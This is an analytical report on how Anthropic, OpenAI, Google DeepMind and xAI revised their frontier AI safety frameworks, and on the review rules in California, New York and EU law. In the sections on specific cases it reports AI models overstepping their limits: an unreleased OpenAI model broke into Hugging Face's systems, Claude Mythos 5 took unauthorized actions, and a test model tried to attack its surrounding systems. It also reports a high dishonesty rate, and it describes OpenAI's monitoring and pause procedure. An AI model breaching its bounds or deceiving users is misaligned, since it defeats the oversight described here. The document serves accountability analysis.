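An earlier level also helps when test results are uncertain, because a developer that cannot tell whether a model has reached a dangerous level can still see that it has passed an easier one and start to prepare. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research. Version 3.4 keeps this sentence, but Anthropic had meanwhile removed two such triggers, the entry-level researcher and a checkpoint for software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The checkpoint was probably out of date by then,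 but Anthropic did not replace it.

The stricter levels do not determine what Google DeepMind would do if its safeguards were not ready. In its first framework, the company said it would put deployment or development on hold or adopt additional protocols, so a pause was only one option from the start. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index, discussed below, judged that the company had since effectively voided its pause commitments. They used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, almost seven weeks after version 3.1 appeared.

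### Anthropic's smaller amendments

The length of an amendment is a poor guide to its effect. In version 2.2, Anthropic changed a footnote and called this a minor revision. Previously, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. After the change, it did not have to protect against any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights, although these are the employees best placed to steal a model.

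Anthropic explained that the biological threat behind ASL-3 requires many people to get hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also thought that the employees who could steal a model were too few to affect the risk much. This is a reasonable argument about amateur weapon-makers, though a single stolen copy could reach many people if the thief published it. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it activated the ASL-3 safeguards and had to start meeting that standard.

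The four amendments of 2026 went in several directions.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Clearer |
| 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust order an outside review and requires its approval of the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
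| 3.4 | Guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Looser |
| 3.4 | Requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public report | Stricter |
| 3.4 | Redefines the threshold for automated research | Clearer, and looser on one reading |

A revision can clarify a safety policy without adding a duty. In version 3.1, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the policy does not cover, but any company is already free to consider stopping its own work.

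The threshold for automated research is harder to classify. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a ninefold yearly improvement from more computing power and better methods would have to become 81-fold (9 × 9).

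The July amendment settled how the threshold applies when AI tools speed up research while something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows it down. If the two effects cancel out, the overall rate of progress stays the same and the model does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than speed up. The new clause will seem clearer to readers who took the old one as a warning of runaway acceleration, but looser to those who took it as a measure of AI's contribution, because a company in this position already depends heavily on AI for its research.

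### Changes missing from the changelogs

Despite Anthropic's promise to record every change, its changelog entry for version 3.0 consists of two sentences, one calling the update a comprehensive rewrite and one linking to a blog post. The post explains the end of the old commitments at length, but several removals appear in neither place:

- the duty to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection;
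- the duty to prepare procedures for pausing training, and to run exercises for that and other incidents;
- the coverage of nuclear and radiological weapons, and the continuing assessment of cyberattack abilities.

GovAI had noticed the last of these and found no explanation for it in the policy. The first matters less than it appears, because Anthropic had already activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when any notice was due. Dropping the exercises is consistent with ending the pause commitment, since a company that no longer expects to pause has less reason to rehearse a pause. Still, a reader who relied on the changelog and the post would have missed all three changes.

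Later changelog entries are more detailed but still incomplete. Under version 3.0, an internal model belonged in a Risk Report if it posed significant extra risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including chemical and biological weapons. By version 3.4, only risks from misalignment and automated research counted for internal models. The changelog lists a refined approach to updates on individual models and a new coverage date, but not the removal of biological risk. Anthropic may have reasoned that outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access, but an insider or a thief could misuse it.

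Anthropic's two accounts of version 3.1 also differ. Its website lists only the two main clarifications. The policy's changelog lists three changes, and there Anthropic admits that the new research threshold "involves some substantive changes". The third change concerns internal feedback on Risk Reports. Version 3.0 had promised feedback from "separate internal reviewers", but Anthropic had dropped the word "separate" by version 3.4.

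None of these omissions is as important as the end of the pause commitment, which Anthropic announced openly.

### The critics and the AI Safety Index

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, accuses OpenAI and Google of evading their own safety rules, xAI of ignoring its rules and Anthropic of changing its rules. Gallagher argues that this pattern is predictable when companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance, and considers Anthropic's case the most important because current laws do not prevent such changes. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. In Gallagher's account, the company is legally accountable for that document while its more detailed policy remains voluntary, so it could drop the pause commitment from the voluntary policy without weakening its legal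 obligations.

The broadest outside assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered public documents and surveyed nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas.

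| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and the institute gives it a C+ elsewhere in the document. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published framework and earned their grades partly by signing outside commitments.

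The reviewers' main complaint about frameworks was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the summary, the institute attributes this view to "reviewers" in general and applies it to all four companies, which makes it look more widely shared than the detailed findings suggest. Anthropic also kept the highest grade for its framework, so the panel evidently preferred a detailed policy without a firm pause to the alternatives.

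The panel was not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to check their claims against the texts, which support most of them. Anthropic's change is clear, and OpenAI did add an exception for competitors' behavior, though with conditions that the reviewers' short summary omits. The claim about Google DeepMind is fair if the company's first framework counts as a promise to pause, which is debatable. The claim about Meta is the hardest to assess because the published findings report backsliding without naming the clause.

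Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's text does permit something close to this. A Risk Report can find that the industry's AI poses a high risk and still justify going ahead because Anthropic's own models add little to that risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any report in which this reasoning plays a major role. Permitting this does not mean Anthropic plans to do it, however, and the company says it expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on amateur weapon-making and sabotage.

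### Whether one company should pause alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

The argument against pausing alone compares the risk from Anthropic's own models that a pause would remove (*a*) with the extra risk if customers and researchers move to less careful developers (*d*) and the extra risk from lost safety research (*s*). A pause lowers total risk only if *a* is greater than *d* + *s*. GovAI's analysis adds another benefit of pausing (*g*), which is that a pause would be a credible signal that the dangers are serious and might push governments and competitors to act. Pausing alone then makes sense if *a* + *g* is greater than *d* + *s*. Neither Anthropic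 nor its critics give numbers for these quantities, so the argument shows only that a lone pause could fail, not that it would.

The old policy also fits this reasoning better than Anthropic suggests. In version 3.0, the company writes that it had committed to acceptable risk levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but the footnote in version 2.2 had already allowed for the possibility that they would not. The rewrite changed the default. Anthropic previously had to maintain strong safeguards unless a competitor's conduct gave it a reason to relax them. It can now proceed with weaker ones unless it leads or every relevant competitor is careful. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

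Anthropic's other reasons concern the thresholds themselves. It had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade governments and competitors of the danger, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently say they were safe, but the tests did not prove they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

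This explains why the thresholds failed to persuade outsiders, but it is a weaker reason to end the pause. The old policy already required Anthropic to act as if a model had crossed the threshold when in doubt, and Anthropic did so and found ASL-3 manageable. Anthropic has also repeatedly reworded the new policy's thresholds, which shows that the new policy did not remove the ambiguity.

The feasibility argument is stronger. Anthropic feared that one company might be unable to implement the safeguards for later levels. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

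According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, since admitting them could force a costly slowdown. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But a policy that rewards a company for overlooking danger is a bad one even if the company has not yet done so. GovAI prefers an open change to a promise that the company would not keep. Some of the pressure remains, because the remaining delay commitments depend on Anthropic deciding that a model is highly capable.

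Gallagher agrees with more of this than the critical tone suggests, and concludes that the old policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". Gallagher and Anthropic also both want outsiders involved. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator. Anthropic writes that third parties should eventually decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough.

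They disagree about what a company owes the public until then. GovAI suggests commitments that would burden a company little and would not depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for the safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain ability level. Version 3.4 contains neither. For most releases, the board learns of the decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it.

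## Cases where a model outran the document

Cases where a developer had a model near a threshold and had to apply the relevant clause help show whether a company's promises suit its models. The texts alone cannot show this.

A clause can fail at that point because it is out of date, because it is so vague that a model triggers a duty on one reading and not on another, or because the company ignores it even though it is clear and suitable. New wording can fix the first two problems but not the third.

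### OpenAI's Astra and the top cyber threshold

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. For a model at the High level, one step below, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deployment. For a Critical model, it must also do so during development, even if it doesn't plan to ever release the model.

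OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in August 2026. After several days of tests, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model, and it announced the finding the next day. Shortly before, during a security test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI changed its practices quickly after these two events.

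| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work piece by piece |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent |
| By 18 August | Extended monitoring and isolation to other capable models, with its largest planned training run on hold |
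| 28 August | Restarted the large run under the new requirements |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra with monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions |

OpenAI did not change the framework in those four weeks. It described the new safeguards in blog posts, some in more detail than the framework usually offers. In the monitoring system OpenAI described on 18 August, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models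 it covers.

The framework was still useful. It singled out Astra for different treatment, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, 25 days before confirming that it had. The company attributed its announcement to a belief in transparency, not to a duty in the framework, but outsiders could tell from the published threshold how serious the finding was.

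The confirmation rested on several tests. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test and found two previously unreported flaws. Human experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. A threshold that mostly dates from 2023 could therefore still be applied to a model three years later.

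### What was out of date in OpenAI's framework

The Hugging Face incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, revealed a weakness in a different part of the framework. Below the Critical level, the main duty to add safeguards begins at deployment, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical before Astra. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident.

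OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The lack of monitoring was partly an error of judgment, since nothing in the framework prevented OpenAI from monitoring its tests. But a framework whose main requirements apply at release is based on the assumption that a model is fairly harmless until then, which the incident showed was no longer true. The August monitoring rules correct this by covering the training and testing of any model at least as capable as Sol, whether or not OpenAI has rated it Critical.

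A second weakness is that Critical is the framework's highest level. Now that Astra has reached it, the framework has no higher threshold to separate Astra from a much more dangerous successor. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that "the models that follow Astra will demand more of us", but readers can't tell from its published levels how much more.

OpenAI cited the incident, the evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its internal research as reasons for a new approach. It also told reporters that the changes were more than a reaction to the breach. According to Constantin's article, the company said that the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. In its own, milder wording, OpenAI called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. The milder version fits the evidence better, because the cyber threshold worked and the gaps were in the rules for training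 and testing and in the lack of a higher level.

OpenAI may not have published a new framework yet because its practices are still changing. When it published guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs in late September, it expected those to change too. Staffing is another possible reason. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In either case, OpenAI could still have made a short amendment to extend monitoring to tests of unreleased models.

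OpenAI has been quicker to update the system card. On 29 September, 26 days after the release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

The framework also doesn't specify how good safeguards must be, only that they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI has other filters for requests the model doesn't refuse. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework gives no figure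 that an outsider could use to check whether they were sufficient.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An earlier dispute about the High level concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework describes safeguards against people who misuse a model and separate safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. The dispute was over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the second kind.

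In the model's system card, OpenAI argued that a model needs those safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous on this point. It had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. It concluded that the model lacked this ability and therefore did not need the safeguards.

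The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with High cyber ability. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own rules and, by doing so, California's SB 53. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier OpenAI model had already done very well on tests of long, independent tasks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law.

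The clause was vague if OpenAI's account is right, and OpenAI ignored it if the Midas Project's is. Either way, the clause would have been just as open to dispute on the day OpenAI wrote it, so its age was not the problem. OpenAI also weakened its position by calling the wording ambiguous in a document published with the model. It evidently knew about the problem before the release and could have amended the sentence first. Ten months after the dispute began, the sentence is still unchanged.

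OpenAI's practice has since moved toward its critics' position. For Astra, OpenAI treated misuse and unauthorized actions by the model as two separate dangers, and required protection against both during development and after release. That settles what protection Critical models need. The framework still does not make clear what High models need, although most of OpenAI's capable models are likely to be at that level.

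### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic found it increasingly hard to show that its models had not crossed its old threshold, the ability to do an entry-level AI researcher's job. In February 2026, it wrote that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had first responded by adding a safeguard without changing the policy. When it launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised sabotage reports, which covered much of the same ground as the written case the threshold required but did not depend on a finding that a model had crossed the threshold. About three months later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

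The old threshold was more vague than outdated. An entry-level researcher's job has no sharp boundary, which did not matter while models could do only a small part of it but became a problem once they could do most of it. A clause can therefore become harder to apply as models improve, even if the facts it assumes have not changed.

Its replacement concerns the speed of AI progress, and Anthropic has reworded it twice. A rate of progress can be measured only over a period, so the models responsible for a doubling may have been in use for months before it appears in the figures. Something like this happened within half a year. The August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the latest wording took effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but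 thought it "plausible that they had crossed" the early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Its review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered.

Anthropic reached its own conclusion in the same week. Its prospectus for a stock market listing had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus to say that it had determined the threshold was met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

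Relying on a forecast is a sensible way to deal with a measure that lags. But the two statements show that the new threshold is still hard to apply, since a company can meet it even when its newest released model has not. Anthropic removed the old threshold partly because ruling out that a model had reached it required subjective judgment, and the new one also requires judgment, about models that don't exist yet.

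### xAI's honesty threshold

Most thresholds in safety frameworks are qualitative, but xAI, the developer of Grok, published a numerical one. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below 50%. MASK compares what a model states under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, and counts contradictions as dishonest.

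In the same month, xAI released a coding model, grok-code-fast-1, and reported a rate of about 72 percent in its model card. xAI said the result did not raise serious concerns because the company did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

The clause was too new to be out of date, and its numerical limit left little room for interpretation. xAI's explanation might justify an exception for coding models, since a test of honesty in conversation may reveal little about a tool that edits software. But the framework had no such exception, and xAI could have added one before the release. Gallagher's charge that xAI ignored its rules is fair on this point. To its credit, xAI published the result that revealed the breach. A company with a vaguer threshold could have released the same model without breaking any stated rule, so the known breaches probably include a disproportionate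 number of exact clauses.

### Whether Anthropic had to delay its next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve its next model's alignment and make the weights harder to steal, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). News reports differ on what has stopped. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters little for the framework because its clause on delays covers both development and deployment.

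That clause applies only to "highly capable" models, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every relevant competitor is careful. The determination of 10 November suggests that Anthropic may have such a model or be close to one, although the policy defines the two thresholds separately. But Anthropic has not announced any finding about its competitors that would trigger the clause.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a hypothetical case in which the clause would require a delay. Anthropic has a two-month lead, and its researchers establish that its main arguments for a model's safety have failed. It must then delay until it has a strong new argument or has used up its lead, at a cost of perhaps $2 billion a day in market value. In the actual delay, Anthropic reported no failure of its safety arguments and set a minimum length in advance, and its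 shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". In the essay announcing the decision, he described Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. That description is accurate on the public evidence, and the framework permitted the delay but did not require it.

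An earlier version of the policy, 2.2, required security against theft by states once AI dramatically accelerated research, unless a competitor's conduct released Anthropic from the duty. Anthropic has now determined that it has met a threshold for accelerated research, and it is delaying training partly to protect its weights. The two thresholds are not defined identically, so this does not prove that the old policy would have required a delay. But it suggests that the February 2026 rewrite turned a likely obligation into a choice, and that Anthropic then chose to do much of what the old policy would probably have required.

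Anthropic had already stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Like OpenAI, it changed its practice after an incident but did not revise its framework. The latest version of the policy predates both the incidents and the pauses.

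Anthropic has made another promise outside the framework. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and proposes that lawmakers require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the waiting periods would add up to 84 days over six generations of models, and considers this hopelessly inadequate. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because that total assumes no useful work happens during the waiting periods. The promise is effectively a long-horizon commitment, because it covers models that do not exist yet. Amodei hopes to formalize these steps over time. Until that happens, Anthropic can drop the waiting period without the board vote required to change the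 policy.

### How long the texts took to change

The table gives the time from the first public sign of each problem to a change in the clause, or to 5 December 2026 if the clause had not changed by then.

| Clause | Main problem | First public sign | Time until the text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards during training and testing | Stale | By August 2026 | About four months so far |
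| OpenAI: safeguards against misaligned models at the High level | Vague, or ignored on the critics' reading | February 2026 | Ten months so far |
| Anthropic: entry-level researcher | Vague | November 2025 | Three months, by removal |
| Anthropic: doubled rate of progress | Vague | After 24 February 2026 | At most 37 days, then reworded again after 97 more |
| xAI: dishonesty rate | Ignored | August 2025 | Not a useful measure, because the clause was usable |

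In the Astra case, OpenAI changed its safeguards within days and released the model within four weeks, but its written framework has lagged by months. The model's safety depended mainly on how quickly the safeguards changed. But customers, regulators and competitors can hold a company only to what it has published, and SB 53 makes the published text legally important. A company whose safeguards are stricter than its framework requires can also return to the lower standard without breaking a written promise.

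Revising a policy quickly does not always improve it. Anthropic addressed its entry-level threshold faster than OpenAI has addressed either of its clauses, but did so by removing a duty that its models were close to triggering.

These cases do not show how often safety frameworks fail to fit the models they govern. Each became known because a company disclosed a problem or a critic noticed one, while clauses that work without dispute seldom make the news. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology, an example that would not appear in a list of failures. Outsiders also have little chance of finding a mismatch when a company publishes few test results, so the absence of cases from Amazon or Nvidia is not evidence that their frameworks fit.

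Calculating a failure rate would require checking every major model released under a framework against every clause that applied to it, including the clauses that caused no problems. OpenAI alone has released at least eight models under the current version of its framework. Two of the problems described here concern models from that period, but this doesn't establish a failure rate of two in eight, because nobody has checked the other releases in the same way and each model falls under many clauses. Even a complete list of public models would omit unreleased internal ones, such as the model that broke into Hugging Face.

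## Review duties in law and in the frameworks themselves

AI developers need to review their safety frameworks and update any that their models have outgrown. Until 2025, only the developers' own promises determined when they did this. California now requires a yearly review, New York will require one from January 2027, and an EU code of practice also calls for reviews after serious incidents.

### What the laws require

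SB 53 covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. The EU code is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The table sets out the review rules in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

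| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2025, to companies that sign |
| Calendar review | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |
| Triggered review | Only on triggers the company chooses | Only on triggers the company chooses | When something has materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it, or will do so |
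| Who sees a change | The public, within 30 days, if it is material | The public, within 30 days, if it is material | The EU's AI Office, unredacted, within five business days |
| Explanation | Published justification | Published justification | Changelog saying how and why |

A review need not lead to a change, since all three texts call for updates only "as appropriate". The two states also let companies decide what triggers an update. A developer must describe any criteria it has for updating its framework, but it doesn't have to adopt any.

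The EU code's examples of what should prompt a review include a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model, and a material change in what a model can do. By that standard, OpenAI had two likely reasons for a review in August 2026: the break-in at Hugging Face and the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI carried one out, because companies send their updates to the AI Office under the code.

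In the code's review, a company must also assess whether its framework suits the way it expects to develop and sell models over the next 12 months, and list any departures from the framework since the last review, with reasons. In the framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far. Neither state requires such a forecast.

New York rewrote its law before it applied to anyone. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which is closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. The review clause now matches California's almost word for word, but New York gives its regulator more power. Both states ask developers to summarize the risks from internal use every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable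 schedule by informing the state, but in New York a new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to it. That office can also write further rules, including one that requires developers to send it their frameworks.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $3 million for violations after the first. Neither law lists a missed annual review as a violation, but both require the framework to explain how the company revisits it, and both penalize a company that does not follow its own framework. A company that has written the yearly review into its framework could therefore face a penalty for skipping it.

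The legal texts can also become outdated. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which may have suited the handful of models it first covered, could cover hundreds within a few years. They recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In California, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature annually, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the law's definitions still capture the most advanced developers.

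### Whether any rule limits weakening

None of the three texts forbids a company from weakening its framework. In California, a developer can remove a safeguard, publish the revised framework with its reasons for the change, and then comply with the revised version. The developer also makes the first judgment about whether a change is material, because the law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. This leaves a lot of room for interpretation. For example, Anthropic and Zhu interpret version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework differently.

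The EU code comes closest to setting a limit. Signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art" and may proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the state of the art depends partly on what other companies do. If all the leading developers dropped a safeguard, that safeguard would be harder to defend as part of the state of the art.

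A California Assembly committee described an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement. The audits would have tested whether a company followed its own protocols, so a company could still have weakened a protocol before an audit.

A ban on weakening frameworks would also protect clauses that should be removed. Gallagher reports Dean Ball's view that it is arguably a strength of SB 53 that it does not prescribe what frameworks contain, since the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical standards but objects to leaving them to the companies. A rule between these positions, which none of the three texts contains, might let a company loosen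 a clause only after an outside body had examined its reasons.

### The companies' own procedures

Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each include a procedure for changes. OpenAI's procedure applies to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the law, but not to the Preparedness Framework.

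| | Anthropic | OpenAI (compliance document) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review of the text | None | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| Triggered review | Updates "as needed" | When changes in law, model abilities, safeguards or industry incidents call for it | When something has materially undermined the framework or adherence to it |
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Any of seven offices or groups, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel | Not stated |
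| Who decides | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The legal department determines which updates are needed; two boards oversee material ones | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version |
| Publication | On or before the effective date | Changes and reasons within 30 days | Not stated |
| Record of changes | Changelog, with redlines for some versions | Changelog promised for material updates | Version dates, with a summary of changes only for version 3.1 |

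Only Anthropic explicitly requires its board to approve changes to its framework. OpenAI presents material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which may or may not include the power to refuse. Google does not name the bodies that review its changes, so outsiders can't tell how senior they are.

California's rule lets a company use a changed framework for up to 30 days before publishing it. Anthropic's own publication rule is stricter, but none of the three companies promises advance notice of framework changes. People who might object to a weaker safety framework may therefore learn of it on the day it takes effect or later, whereas OpenAI gave its customers 30 days to prepare for its November usage policy.

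Google's summary for version 3.1 lists six changes. For versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google provides only dates and links to the old files, so readers have to compare the texts to find what changed. None of the three companies promises copies with the changes marked.

Anthropic has revised its framework most often, but it has no fixed date for reviewing it. It does promise regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy and, about once a year, an outside review that covers only whether it followed its main procedures, so neither is designed to find an outdated threshold.

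Anthropic once had a rule aimed at that problem. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, it committed to reconsidering all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of required safeguards. It moved to the ASL-3 safeguards two months later. Its only amendment to the policy that month did not change the thresholds, though it may have reconsidered them. Version 3.4 no longer contains the commitment.

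### The missed testing deadline

The best-documented missed interval is the three-month deadline for model tests in Anthropic's first policy. When it introduced version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve elicitation (getting a model to show everything it can do) and had made the tests better.

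Anthropic then doubled the testing interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation", and clarified how to measure it. It added in the changelog that the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. It kept the other trigger, so a fourfold increase in effective compute would still have required new tests.

A critic could object that a company that misses its own deadline should not respond by doubling the time it allows itself. A three-day delay might justify a grace period of a week or two, but not three more months between tests. A company that writes and enforces its own rules could treat any inconvenient promise the same way. Anthropic could also have kept the deadline and assigned more people to the tests.

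In the same review, Anthropic also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N, in which testers let a model try a task many times and take its best result. Tests without them can underestimate a model, and a rushed test that misses a dangerous ability is worse than a careful one a few weeks later. If the teams had no time for these techniques, the schedule was probably too tight, which is Anthropic's best defense. But the gaps also weaken its claim that the extra three days produced high-quality tests.

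The review listed four shortfalls, and Anthropic dealt with three of them at least partly by changing the policy:

- it extended the interval;
- it removed an ambiguity about whether it could replace its test tasks without amending the policy;
- it dropped a requirement to build a sixfold safety margin into its tests, because it could not predict that margin with confidence.

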